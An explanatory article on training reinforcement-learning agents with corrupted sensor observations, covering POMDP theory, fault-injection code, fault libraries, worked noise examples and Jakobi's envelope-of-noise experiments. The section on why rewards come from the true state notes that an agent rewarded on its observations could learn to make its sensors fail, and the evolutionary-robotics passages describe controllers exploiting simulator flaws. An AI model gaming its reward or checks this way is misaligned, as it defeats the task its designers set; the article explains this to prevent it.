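# Training reinforcement-learning agents on deliberately corrupted observations

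## What the agent sees, what the simulator knows, and where faults are added

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts on an environment, which changes and returns a number called the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. The environment can be a robot's surroundings, a game or the cooling plant of a data centre. Much of the training happens in a simulator, a program that imitates the environment, because practice there is fast and falls cause no damage. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, describes how the company Figure gathered the equivalent of years of walking practice in a few hours of simulation, after which the real robot walked without further adjustment.

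Other skills transfer badly. Lee gives the example of hammering a nail, where a slight error in the simulated forces between hand and hammer can produce a technique that works only in the simulator. Roboticists call this mismatch between simulation and reality the sim-to-real gap, and it involves information as well as physics. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) contrast real systems with the usual training set-up, in which the agent has full visibility of the system and no latency. Real sensors are noisy, their data can arrive late or not at all, and tracking software sometimes attaches a reading to the wrong object. Designers can build such defects into training by corrupting the data between the simulator and the agent, which then has to learn to act on information that is partly wrong.

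### True state, observation and belief

The true state is the full situation as the simulator represents it. For a walking robot, this includes the position and speed of every joint, the friction of the floor, and the force on each foot. The observation is what the agent receives at one time step, after the effects of the sensors and any injected faults. A fault is any way the observation differs from the true state. The policy is the function, usually a neural network, that maps observations to actions.

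Textbooks often treat what the agent sees and what the simulator knows as the same thing. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) starts with a general scheme in which the environment has a hidden world state, the agent receives observations derived from it, and the agent updates its own internal state with each observation. It then describes the common simplification, which assumes that the observation reveals the hidden state and uses the same letter for all three. The result is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the present state contains all the information from the past that helps predict the future. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also use "state" and "observation" interchangeably unless they specify otherwise, so readers of this literature have to check which one an author means.

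Corrupted observations call for the version that keeps them apart, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits it to Åström in 1965 and describes it as a generalization of the MDP in which the agent cannot use the underlying state to choose its actions. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) writes it as a list of eight items. With Ω for the set of observations, the list is (S, A, Ω, T, O, R, ρ₀, γ), where

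- S is the set of possible true states, A the set of actions and Ω the set of possible observations;
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′;
- O(o | s) is the probability that the agent receives observation o when the true state is s;
- R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s;
- ρ₀(s) is the probability of starting in state s;
- γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, is the discount factor, which makes a reward k steps away count for only γᵏ of its face value.

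The training algorithm searches for the policy that maximizes the expected value of Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ). The reward depends on the state s, but the agent sees only the observation o. An MDP is the special case without Ω and O.

Since one observation may fit several states, an agent does better if it keeps a belief, an estimate of the true state given everything it has observed so far. Bayes' rule gives the exact update. After action a and new observation o, the belief in each state s′ becomes

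b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s).

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action, and the factor in front weights it by how likely that state is to produce the new reading. Suppose a robot gives even odds to a door being open or shut. If its sensor is right nine times in ten, the reading "open" raises its belief that the door is open from 0.5 to 0.9. If the sensor is right six times in ten, the belief rises only to 0.6. In a simulator with perfect sensors, the belief jumps to 1, and training never penalises an agent for treating each reading as certain. Few neural-network agents compute this formula explicitly, but training affects how much they trust their readings in the same way.

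Injecting a fault therefore means changing O, but some faults also require a larger state s. A delayed reading depends on an earlier state, and a frozen sensor's reading depends on when the sensor froze. Neither fits the form O(o | s) unless s also includes the contents of the delay buffer and the condition of each sensor. The full state of a simulator with faults thus includes more than the physical scene, and the agent can seldom determine the added part from one observation, which affects which kinds of policy can cope.

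Distribution shift is a difference between the situations or observations an agent meets in training and those it meets in use. Domain randomization is training across many versions of a simulator whose settings the designer draws at random. In one experiment by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, the agent swings up and balances a pole on a cart, and the pole's length changes between episodes. At the hardest setting, the length ranges from 0.3 to 3.0, compared with a standard length of 1.0. This is dynamics randomization, because it changes the physics but leaves the observations accurate.

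Murphy's book uses "world model" for both the law by which the environment evolves and the agent's internal predictor. Here, "the modelled world" means the simulator as its designers built it, with sensors that work as the designers believe they do, and "a learned world model" means a network inside the agent that estimates the present situation and predicts the next observations. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, for instance, the agent is not given the transition function T or the observation function O and has to learn both from experience. An agent that learns them from clean data alone will learn an O without faults.

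### One step of the simulator

Fault injection occupies a few lines between the sensors and the policy. In outline, a simulator that supports it does the following each time the agent acts:

```
def step(action):
    t        = t + 1
    state    = advance(state, action)         # 1  true state moves on
    rew      = reward(state, action)          # 2  scored on the true state
    clean[t] = read_sensors(state)            # 3  exact readings
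    obs = clean[max(0, t - delay)]            # 4  old data
    obs = swap_identities(obs, swap_prob)     # 5  right reading, wrong object
    obs = obs + gaussian(0, sigma)            # 6  noise
    obs = mask(obs, miss_prob)                # 7  missing readings
    return obs, rew                           #    the policy receives obs
```

Lines 4 to 7 are corruption operators, which turn a clean observation into a faulty one. The numbers `delay`, `swap_prob`, `sigma` and `miss_prob` set their severity. When all four are zero, the agent receives the exact readings, as in ordinary training. A curriculum, a rule that changes the severity as training proceeds, only needs to change these numbers.

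The order of the operators is a modelling decision. The mask should come last, because noise added after it would turn a missing reading into a small random number, which the policy could not tell from a live reading near zero. The best place for the noise is less clear. If the delay varies, the buffer may deliver the same old reading twice. Noise added after the buffer would make the two copies differ, so the agent could average them and recover some accuracy. A real message that arrives twice carries the same error both times, so a designer who cares about this case should add the noise before the buffer. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library of training methods and test faults, makes the user list the order explicitly, and it gives each operator its own seeded stream of random numbers so that anyone can replay a combination of faults exactly.

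### Why the reward comes from the true state

Line 2 computes the reward before any faults are added, and moving it to the end would spoil the training. In a reaching task, for example, the reward might be minus the distance in metres between hand and target, so that zero is the best possible score. If the hand is 30 centimetres away, the correct reward is −0.30. Now suppose the distance sensor fails and the simulator substitutes its default value, zero. A reward computed from the observation would also be zero, just when the agent can no longer sense how far away the target is. If the agent can influence when the sensor fails, say by turning a camera away, it will learn to make it fail. A frozen sensor has a similar effect, because the agent keeps receiving the reward for where it used to be.

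Noise that averages zero also averages out of a reward proportional to the reading. Many rewards have thresholds, however, and noise can change which side of the threshold a reading falls on. If a task gives a reward of 1 when a hand is within 5 centimetres of the target, the agent will sometimes be rewarded at 6 centimetres and sometimes go unrewarded at 4.

The designer wants the agent to learn the actual consequences of acting on a bad reading. If a simulated car crashes because it relied on a wrong position, it must receive the penalty for the crash, whatever its sensors reported. Chen and colleagues therefore define an observation fault as one that changes only what the policy receives, and they treat corrupting the reward as a separate intervention with its own formula.

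Delays need particular care because they can change which state and action determine the reward. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues write the reward under an action delay of n steps as r(sₜ, aₜ₋ₙ), which uses the current state and the action that has only now taken effect. Under an observation delay, they write r(sₜ₋ₙ, aₜ). Taken literally, this means the reward depends on the current action and the outdated state in the agent's observation, so an agent trained that way has little reason to compensate for the lag. Their software has separate settings for observation and reward delays, so a user can delay observations while keeping rewards current.

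Outside a simulator, it is hard to keep observation faults out of the reward. A real robot has no variable that holds the true state, so its reward has to come from sensors, either the ones it acts on or better instruments installed for the purpose. In Murphy's diagram of a small agent in a large world, the agent computes the reward itself by comparing its internal state with its goal, so a fault in the observation passes directly into the reward. In a simulator, reading the true state takes one line of code. The same access allows a privileged critic, a value-estimating network that receives the true state during training while the policy receives the corrupted observation.

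### Two catalogues of faults

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues released an open-source package, realworldrl-suite, that adds their set of faults to standard simulated tasks. In one task, the agent controls a pole on a cart. In the others, it must learn to walk as a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot or a humanoid. Four of the faults act on observations.

| Fault | What reaches the agent | Settings | Values tried |
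|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | The reading plus a new random error at every step | Standard deviation | 0 to 2.3 |
| Dropped | Zero in place of the reading | Probability for each reading; length of the failure | 0 to 0.7; 0 to 50 steps |
| Stuck | The last value, repeated | Probability for each reading; length of the failure | 0 to 0.7; 0 to 50 steps |
| Delayed | The observation from n steps earlier | n | 0 to 20 steps |

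Dropped and stuck sensors have two severity settings, failure probability and duration, which interact strongly. Suppose that a working sensor fails with probability 0.05 at each step and cannot fail again until it recovers. The agent loses 5% of that sensor's readings if each failure lasts one step, but about 51% if each lasts 20 steps. The longer gaps are also harder to compensate for than scattered ones. A failure probability is therefore hard to interpret without a duration. The suite has no operator for identity errors.

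The library by Chen and colleagues, dated October 2026, covers more types of disturbance and classifies them differently. The authors call a disturbance a shift and classify it first by where it enters the loop between agent and environment.

| Source of the shift | What changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | How the environment responds to an action | Gravity, friction, body mass, sudden pushes |
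| Observation | What the policy receives | Noise, bias, bounded attacks |
| Action | The command that reaches the motors | Noise, a constant offset, a force against the chosen action |
| Reward or cost | The feedback for learning or for safety checks | Noisy or biased rewards |
| Latency | The timing of sensing, acting and control | Late observations, late actions, uneven control periods |
| Semantics | The appearance or layout of the scene | Colour, blur, a goal in a new place |

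A second label, the mode, records how the library builds the disturbance. Stochastic operators draw it at random, parametric ones apply a fixed value, and adversarial ones compute a bounded disturbance that hurts the current policy. Non-stationary operators vary the severity over time, and composition stacks several disturbances. A complete specification also includes the factor that the disturbance acts on, the disturbance's magnitude, a rule for when to draw a new value, an optional schedule and a random seed.

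Some otherwise similar faults differ in how they draw new values. The operators `gauss` and `uniform` draw a new error at every step, `bias` draws one offset and holds it for the whole episode, and `shift` adds an offset that the user has chosen in advance. The older suite adds noise of the same standard deviation to every reading, whatever its scale. If a joint's speed typically varies by 5 units and its angle by 0.2, noise of 0.1 is 2% of the speed's spread but half of the angle's. The operator `relative` corrects this by setting the noise's standard deviation to each reading's usual spread times a common factor, so a setting of 0.10 gives noise of 0.5 on the speed and 0.02 on the angle.

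The adversarial operator searches for a small change to the observation, at most ε in any one reading, that alters the policy's action. It works only with differentiable feed-forward networks, so it cannot be used with policies that carry memory from step to step.

Chen and colleagues also model delays more finely than the 2020 suite, which delays observations by whole steps. They keep a time-stamped history and interpolate between entries. In their tests on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that receives a command every 8 milliseconds, some delays lie between 2 and 4 milliseconds, which a buffer of whole steps would have to round to zero or a full step. If a joint stood at 1.0 at the previous step and at 1.2 now, a delay of 4 milliseconds yields 1.1. This is smoother than a queue of discrete messages, which would deliver either 1.0 or 1.2.

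The library's index of operators has no entry for a dropped or stuck reading, although its definition of an observation shift mentions missing feedback. It also has no entry for a reading with the wrong label. The closest is a "swap" among the semantic operators, but those change the scene's appearance or move an object in it. A designer still has to write the code for these two of the four kinds of fault in the pipeline above or, for missing data, use the older suite.

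By default, the two catalogues are also used in different experiments, so their scores are not interchangeable. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained and measured the same policy with the fault switched on, so their curves show how well an algorithm learns under that fault. Chen and colleagues normally train on the undisturbed task, freeze the policy and add the shifts only for the test. In their tests, robust methods scored higher on average than standard ones, but both deteriorated as the shifts grew. Some methods in their library do disturb training, by randomizing the physics or training an adversary against the policy.

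### Hooks in a present-day simulator

Current simulators offer places to attach such operators. robosuite's *Sim-to-Real Transfer*, a documentation page for a robot simulation framework built on the physics engine MuJoCo, points out that MuJoCo's sensors are deterministic and free of delay by default, which is often unrealistic. The framework therefore wraps each sensor in an object called an Observable. The true value passes through three functions in turn, `sensor`, `corrupter` and `filter`, and each Observable also has a sampling rate and a `delayer` function that simulates lag. The user can replace any of these while the simulation runs. Noise on the joint angles of an arm takes a few lines:

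```
def add_noise(reading):
    return reading + np.random.normal(0, 0.01, size=reading.shape)

env.modify_observable(
    observable_name="robot0_joint_pos",
    attribute="corrupter",
    modifier=add_noise,
)
```

The documentation's example replaces the filter with one that stores every reading in a buffer before passing it on unchanged. In that example, the arm receives 10 commands a second while the joint sensor takes 40 readings a second. A designer could also replace the filter with one that smooths the readings or holds an old one.

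These hooks handle one sensor at a time, and the documentation says that a filter should return a value of the same type and shape as its input. This works for noise, bias and delay, but a missing reading needs a filler value, and the designer must add a separate flag if the policy is to recognize it as filler. An identity swap involves at least two readings, so it fits best one stage later, in the dictionary of observations that the simulator returns after each step.

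In robosuite, a separate class called DynamicsModder changes physical properties such as mass, friction and damping. One example gives a small cube a mass of 5 and sharply raises its friction. Sensor readings of the cube's motion remain exact unless the user also changes an Observable.

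## How training on corrupted observations differs from training on a better model

A designer can try to narrow the sim-to-real gap by making the simulator more accurate, training across many versions of its physics, or corrupting the agent's observations. A project can combine all three, but they optimize different quantities. For example, changing a cube's mass addresses a different problem from adding noise to the sensor that tracks it. Only corrupted observations penalize an agent for relying too much on a sensor reading.

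### Three objectives

Let J(π; ξ, ψ) be the expected discounted reward that policy π collects in a simulator, with reward computed from the true state. Here ξ is the simulator's physical settings, such as masses and friction, and ψ is the fault severity, which is zero when the readings are exact.

| Remedy | Training looks for the policy π that maximizes | The designer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| A more accurate simulator | J(π; ξ̂, 0) | ξ̂, the best estimate of the real physics |
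| Dynamics randomization | The average of J(π; ξ, 0) over ξ drawn from p | p, a distribution over physical settings |
| Corrupted observations | The average of J(π; ξ₀, ψ) over ψ drawn from q | The corruption operators and q, a distribution over severities |

In the last row, ξ₀ is the simulator's standard physics.

In a more accurate simulator, the policy learns the right actions for one set of physical settings. Engineers estimate those settings by system identification, which means recording how the real system moves and finding the values that make the simulator best match the recording. According to *Reticulating Splines*, a blog post from a graduate seminar on feedback, learning and adaptation, an expensive robot always runs with its low-level controllers switched on, and engineers cannot determine its parameters from recordings made that way. Suppose the robot's next position is x′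 = Ax + Bu and the built-in controller always sets u = −x. The next position is then 0.5x whether A = 1 and B = 0.5 or A = 0.9 and B = 0.4. Both pairs fit the recordings equally well, although the two robots would respond differently to a new controller. The post also mentions a paper on autonomous driving in which a simple, inaccurate model with a low sampling rate performed as well as a more accurate one.

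Dynamics randomization replaces the single estimate of the physics with a range. *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (2019) gives the masses and damping coefficients of a robot's links as examples of settings to draw at random. The policy has to do well on average across the draws. Memory helps because the first few movements reveal something about the physics. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), Chen, Hu and colleagues model the simulator as drawing one set of physics per episode and hiding it from the agent. The agent always knows where things are, but has to infer the physics from what has happened so far.

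Corrupting observations does the reverse, changing what the agent sees but not the physics or the reward. Mahajan and Zhang (2023), in *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, model such changes by writing the observation as f(s, θ), where s is the true state and θ describes the sensor set-up. Their examples include a sensor in a slightly different position on a car and a calibration that shifts with wear. Their theory assumes that the agent knows θ and that no observation fits two different states. Many faults violate both assumptions, and they acknowledge that their guarantees can fail when one observation fits several states. In that case, the agent also has to learn how much to trust each reading.

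Papers draw these boundaries in different places. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) lists sensor noise beside mass and friction among the factors that domain randomization varies, but in its formal model only the physics varies and the agent observes everything. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) also counts three remedies, but its three are system identification, domain randomization and adversarial training, which prepares the agent for the worst simulator in a set instead of the average one.

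### One target and one reading

A small task is enough to compare the remedies. A target has position x, which varies between trials with mean 0 and variance 1. The agent receives a reading y = x + n, where n is an error unrelated to x. The agent then picks a number a, and its loss is (a − x)².

Suppose the agent learns a rule of the form a = ky. It misses the target by (k − 1)x + kn, so its expected loss is

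(k − 1)² + k²v,

where v is the mean square of the error n. In a clean simulator v = 0, and the loss is smallest at k = 1, so the agent learns a = y. With random noise of variance 1, v = 1 and the minimum moves to k = 1/2, so the agent learns a = y/2. If the target and the noise both follow normal distributions, no other rule does better, however complicated.

| Error in the reading at test time | Loss of a = y (trained clean) | Loss of a = y/2 (trained with noise) |
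|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.25 |
| Noise of variance 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Constant bias b, no noise | b² | 0.25 + 0.25b² |

Training with noise halves the loss under noise but adds 0.25 to the loss on clean observations. The last row shows a fault that neither agent met in training, a bias of b in the reading. The noise-trained agent halves the whole reading, including the bias, but still has 0.25 of loss because it responds too weakly to the target's real movements. Its loss is lower than the other agent's only when b² exceeds 1/3, which means |b| exceeds about 0.58.

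The factor of one half is also what the belief update prescribes. Hu and colleagues study linear systems with noisy observations, where the Kalman filter, a standard estimator, computes the belief as

(1 − LC) × prediction + L × reading, with L = ΣC / (C²Σ + 1).

Here C is the sensor's scale, Σ is the variance of the prediction's error, and the 1 is the variance of the sensor noise. Before the reading arrives, the best prediction of the target is 0, and its error has variance 1, so Σ = 1. With C = 1 as well, L = 1/2, the same weight that training with noise produced.

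To illustrate the other two remedies, suppose the readings are exact and a motor of strength m turns the agent's command u into the action a = mu. If the designer measures m = 0.8 and corrects the simulator, the agent learns u = 1.25y. If the designer knows only that m may be 0.5 or 1.5, and trains on both equally often, the agent learns u = 0.8y, which has an average cost of 0.2, compared with 0.25 for u = y.

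The multiplier of 0.8 also happens to dampen sensor noise a little. If the designer had drawn m from 0.4 and 0.8, the same training would have produced u = 1.5y, which passes more of the noise on to the motor. With a single reading, every remedy changes the same multiplier, so one can't tell from the multiplier alone whether an agent has learned about its sensor or its motor.

### What a second reading adds

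Give the agent another sensor, with independent noise of variance 1, and let it choose a = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂. Its expected loss under noise is

(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + w₁² + w₂².

The first term penalizes responding too weakly or too strongly, and the other two penalize the noise each weight lets through. The loss is smallest at w₁ = w₂ = 1/3, so the agent learns a = (y₁ + y₂)/3. Its loss is 1/3, compared with 1/2 for the best rule that uses only one reading.

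In a clean simulator the two readings are identical and only the first term remains, which is zero whenever the weights add up to 1. An agent therefore has zero loss whether it uses only the first sensor, with weights (1, 0), averages the two, with (0.5, 0.5), or uses weights of (3, −2). Under noise the losses are 1, 0.5 and 13. Clean training does not distinguish between these weights, so the outcome depends on where the weights started. Gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a neural network, moves both weights by the same amount here because the two inputs are always equal. An agent that starts at (0.9, −0.3) finishes at (1.1, −0.1) without learning that the second sensor could help under noise.

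If training randomizes the motor's strength m between two values, 0.5 and 1.5, the loss depends only on the sum of the two sensor weights and is lowest when that sum is 0.8. The pairs (0.8, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (3, −2.2) are still equally good, so the agent learns how strongly to act but not which sensor is more reliable.

The equations of Hu and colleagues show the same separation in a more general setting. For a known linear system, the best action is −K times the belief. The matrix B, which turns commands into motion, includes the strength of the motors. B appears in the formula for K but not in the formula for L, the weight on each reading. For two sensors with equal noise, the formula for L gives each reading a weight of 1/3, as before.

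Averaging is a weak form of cross-checking because it reduces an error without detecting it. If the first reading is off by 3 and the second is exact, the noise-trained agent loses about 1.1, compared with 9 for an agent that relies on the first sensor alone. Under steady normal noise, the gap between the two readings doesn't indicate which one is worse, so the agent gains nothing by examining it. An agent can learn to discard outliers only if its training includes occasional large faults, so that a wide gap is evidence that something has failed.

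### Jakobi and the envelope of noise

Much of the reasoning behind this kind of training comes from evolutionary robotics in the 1990s. Researchers in that field generated a population of neural networks, scored each as a robot controller, and bred new ones from the best, rather than training one network by reinforcement learning. Thousands of trials on a real robot took too long, so they used simulators, and the networks readily evolved to exploit whatever was unrealistic in the simulation. A policy can exploit the errors of a learned world model in the same way.

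*Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* cites 1990 work by Schultz and colleagues on adding noise to a simulator. In 1992, Husbands and Harvey suggested that noise beyond the robot's own might blur the simulator's deficiencies. In 1995, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested how much noise was best, in experiments described in *Noise and The Reality Gap*. They measured the sensor and motor noise of the Khepera, a wheeled robot under six centimetres across with eight infrared sensors. They then evolved controllers in simulators with no noise, with the measured amount, and with twice the measured standard deviation. They made five runs at each noise level for each of two tasks, and scored out of ten how closely the real robot's behaviour matched the simulation.

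| Noise in the simulator | Match, avoiding obstacles | Match, seeking a light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured on the robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Twice as large | 6.8 | 5.4 |

These scores are averages of five marks given by eye, so small differences mean little. The individual failures are more informative. One controller from the noiseless simulator relied on turning exactly ninety degrees each time to circle the room. The real robot's turns varied, and the network ignored the sensors on one side, so the robot ran into things.

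Doubling the noise in the simulator caused a different failure. One light-seeking controller used two sensors that received too little light to drive the robot forward when it faced the lamp. In the simulator, noise regularly pushed both signals over the threshold, so the robot advanced. The real sensors were less noisy, and the real robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall. The controller had evolved to rely on the excess noise because it was present in every trial.

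Jakobi (1997) turned this lesson into a method in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*. He divides a simulator into a base set and implementation aspects. The base set contains the interactions between robot and world that the designer believes are real, such as the way an infrared sensor responds to a nearby wall. The implementation aspects are everything else the programmer had to fill in to make the program run. A controller that depends on an implementation aspect will probably fail in reality, because nothing in the real world corresponds to that aspect.

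The designer varies each implementation aspect so widely from trial to trial that a controller can score reliably only by ignoring it, but varies the base set only slightly, enough to make controllers tolerate the model's errors. Both kinds of variation have to happen between trials, because controllers will evolve to rely on noise that has the same character in every trial, as the light-seeker did.

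In the target example, suppose the second reading is an artefact of the simulator. If the designer adds noise of variance 100 to it and keeps the noise on the first reading at variance 1, training produces weights of about 0.498 and 0.005. The agent almost ignores the artefact and weights the first reading nearly as it would if that were the only reading.

Jakobi tested the method on two robots. In the first task, a Khepera drove down a corridor, passed a light on one side, and had to turn towards that side at a T-junction. His simulator was about 300 lines of code and contained no junction. It modelled an endless straight corridor, then moved the robot into a second corridor at a right angle to the first. This left a continuous wall behind the robot where the real maze has an opening. Jakobi therefore made the readings from that stretch of wall high in some trials, low in others and random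 in the rest. On the real robot, the evolved controller succeeded in all 60 trials, across three corridor widths.

The second robot carried a camera and had to steer towards a white triangle and away from a white square while lamps flashed overhead at different rates. Jakobi assumed only that the black walls would give brightness values from 0 to 13 and the shapes 14 or 15. How the values varied within those limits was an implementation aspect. In some trials they changed over time, in others when the robot turned, and in others they stayed constant. The real robot reached the triangle in 98 of 100 trials with the triangle on the right and 97 of 100 with it on the left. Controllers that earlier researchers had evolved on the real machine succeeded about 80% of the time in favourable light and failed completely under the flashing lamps.

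These results show that a crude simulator can be enough, but not how much the variation contributed, because Jakobi reports no controllers evolved in the same simulators without it. The variation also made the search harder. Repeated runs with the type of network from the earlier work produced no reliable controller, so Jakobi had to change the design.

### How the result depends on the chosen distribution

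Randomized training maximizes average reward, so the outcome depends on how often each case appears. The theory paper by Chen and colleagues makes this precise for physics. A policy's shortfall in a simulator is the reward it loses there compared with the best policy for that simulator. If some policy has a shortfall of at most C in every simulator of the set, the trained policy's average shortfall is also at most C, because its average reward is the highest. Shortfalls are never negative, so if simulators close to reality make up a share ν of the draws, the average shortfall among them is at most C/ν. This bound is 10C for a share of 10% and 1,000C for a share of 0.1%. A further term accounts for the remaining difference between those simulators and reality.

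For M equally likely simulators and a task of H steps, the paper's full bound on the shortfall grows in proportion to √(M³H log(MH)). The bound per step shrinks as the task gets longer, because a policy with memory has time to identify which simulator's physics it is in. Actual policies may do much better than this upper limit. The bound also assumes that one of the simulators is the real system. Hu and colleagues object that when settings vary continuously, the designer can hardly rely on drawing near-copies of reality with any fixed probability.

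Chen and colleagues proved their theorems for agents that see the exact state. The averaging argument itself works equally well if the designer randomizes faults, with ν now the share of training episodes whose faults resemble the real ones. In the target example, the dependence is easy to calculate:

| Noise variance in training | Rule learned | Loss with no noise | Loss at variance 1 | Loss at variance 4 |
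|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a = y | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.25 | a = 0.8y | 0.04 | 0.68 | 2.60 |
| 1 | a = 0.5y | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 4 | a = 0.2y | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

In each test condition, the agent trained under that condition performs best. Training on a mix of severities produces a compromise. If the simulator draws a noise variance of 0 or 1 with equal probability for each episode, the best multiplier is 2/3, which is ideal for neither. An agent with memory could do better by adjusting its multiplier according to how much successive readings of a stationary target vary.

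The distribution also assumes something about how faults occur together. The rule a = (y₁ + y₂)/3 is correct for independent errors. If both sensors share a power supply and always have the same error, the second reading adds no information, and the agent's loss is 0.56 instead of the 0.33 it had in training. That is still lower than the loss of 1 for an agent trained on clean observations. *Reticulating Splines* describes a similar mistake in control theory, where engineers who test only independent disturbances can convince themselves that an unstable system is stable.

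Carvalho and Nolfi (2022), in *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics*, say that the field still lacks methods for choosing the ranges for a robot's starting state and for the noise in its sensors.

One partial answer is to fit the distribution to data. Fickinger and colleagues analyse methods that choose the mean and spread of a normal distribution over physical settings to make transitions recorded from the real system as probable as possible. The agent then trains in simulations with settings drawn from this distribution. They prove that with enough data the fitted distribution converges to the true settings and its spread shrinks to zero. The proof requires, among other conditions, that the real system belongs to the simulator family and that only one distribution explains the data.

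With unlimited data, this form of randomization becomes system identification. That is useful for friction, which has a definite value on a given floor, but less so for rare faults. If no sensor failed while the engineers were recording, the same procedure applied to failure rates would give an estimate of zero. The theory also assumes that the recordings contain true states. Real recordings contain sensor readings, so if the fit ignores sensor errors, some of them will end up in the estimates of the physics.

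### The objection that this is only another model

*Reticulating Splines* raises the main objection by asking, "What's the right distribution of coefficients of friction?" The post treats randomized training as a variant of dual control, which since the 1960s has minimized expected cost over a distribution of unknown parameters and has always needed a good prior guess at that distribution. The objection applies to sensors too, because a designer who adds noise replaces a model of a perfect sensor with a model of a faulty one. The new model can also be wrong, and the policy can fit its quirks, as the light-seeking controller did.

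Corrupting observations can make a simulator more accurate if engineers measure a sensor's noise and add exactly that noise. The best matches in the 1995 experiments came from doing this.

A designer needs less knowledge to teach caution than to make accurate predictions. If the designer of the target task trains an agent with noise of variance τ², that agent beats a clean-trained one whenever the real error has a mean square above τ²/(2 + τ²), which is always less than half of τ². Training with noise therefore still beats clean training if the designer overestimates the error's mean square twofold or underestimates it by any factor. The shape of the error does not matter, so a constant bias lowers the agent's performance as much as random noise with the same mean square.

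This tolerance is limited because the calculation assumes that the error is unrelated to the target. Suppose a damaged sensor reports only a fifth of the true value, so that y = 0.2x. The clean-trained agent loses 0.64, while the agent that learned a = y/2 loses 0.81, because noise training taught it to shrink readings that were too extreme and these readings are already too small.

Jakobi similarly claims that even very inaccurate simulators can produce controllers that work in reality, provided the designer varies the right things by the right amount. His maze without a junction supports this claim, at least for small robots and simple tasks, but he notes that nobody had yet tried the method on robots with complicated movement, such as insect-like walkers. The designer still has to decide which features the agent may rely on. Jakobi says the hardest part of making the implementation aspects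 unreliable is identifying them, since many are subtle by-products of the programming. He also warns that if the designer excludes too much, the remaining features may not be enough for the task. In the target example, noise of variance 100 on the only reading would train the agent to answer with about a hundredth of what it saw.

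## Sensor noise, bias and drift

The target task gave the agent one reading per trial, so it could only scale that reading up or down. A real controller reads its sensors many times a second, so how the errors change over time matters as much as their size. If a position sensor is typically off by 5 millimetres, a policy can reduce the error by averaging several readings when the error changes at every step, but not when the same error lasts all day.

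### Four formulas

Let xₜ be the true value at step t and yₜ the reading. N(0, σ²) stands for a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

| Error | Formula | When the simulator draws | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step noise | yₜ = xₜ + εₜ, with εₜ from N(0, σ²) | Every step | Electrical noise |
| Bias | yₜ = xₜ + b, with b from N(0, β²) | Once per episode | A camera mounted slightly askew |
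| Drift | yₜ = xₜ + dₜ, with dₜ = dₜ₋₁ + ηₜ and ηₜ from N(0, q²) | A small increment every step | A position worked out by adding up speeds |
| State-dependent noise | yₜ = xₜ + εₜ, with εₜ from N(0, σ(sₜ)²) | Every step, at a size set by the state | A depth camera facing a distant wall |

Drift of this kind is a random walk. If it starts at zero, its standard deviation after t steps is q√t. With q at 1 millimetre and 50 steps a second, the typical error is 10 millimetres after 2 seconds and 100 millimetres after 200 seconds.

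One corruption operator can combine all four:

```
def start_episode():
    bias  = normal(0, beta)
    drift = 0

def corrupt(clean, state):
    drift = drift + normal(0, q)
    return clean + bias + drift + normal(0, sigma(state))
```

The variables `bias` and `drift` keep their values between steps. Moving the bias draw into `corrupt` would produce more step noise instead of a bias.

Current projects often combine step noise and bias. In *InsertAnything* (2026), a robot learns to fit parts into holes. The simulator shifts the hole's reported position by a fixed random error with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre on each axis, then adds step noise of 0.5 or 1 millimetre. It also multiplies the force readings by one random factor throughout each episode, because a badly calibrated sensor can have the wrong scale as well as the wrong zero.

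Depth cameras are the standard case of state-dependent noise. A stereo camera works out distance from the shift of an object between two images, and that shift is proportional to 1/d, where d is the distance. A small error e in 1/d becomes an error of about d²e in the distance. With e at 0.02 per metre, the camera is off by 2 centimetres at 1 metre and by 8 centimetres at 2 metres. *E2E-Fly* (2026), a training system for drones, produces this pattern by adding Gaussian noise to 1/d instead of d. Sun, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Now You See That*, write the size of the noise directly as

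σ(d) = |c₀ + c₁d + c₂d²|,

and draw the three coefficients between −0.03 and 0.03 for each simulated robot, because no two cameras are alike. If all three are 0.01, the standard deviation is 1.75 centimetres at half a metre and 7 centimetres at 2 metres. The coefficients can also have opposite signs, so some of the simulated cameras become more accurate with distance over part of their range.

### What averaging removes

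Suppose the target from the earlier example stays still while the agent takes n readings, each with step noise of variance 1. The best answer is n/(n + 1) times the average reading, and the expected loss is 1/(n + 1). This loss is 0.5 after one reading, 0.1 after nine and 0.01 after 99.

With a bias of variance 1 instead of the step noise, every reading in the trial is identical, so the best answer remains half the reading, and the loss stays at 0.5 however long the agent waits. A target at 1 with no bias produces the same readings as a target at 0 with a bias of 1.

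Under drift, patience can make things worse. If the readings contain step noise and a drift that starts at zero, the average of the first n has an error variance of

σ²/n + q²(n + 1)(2n + 1)/(6n).

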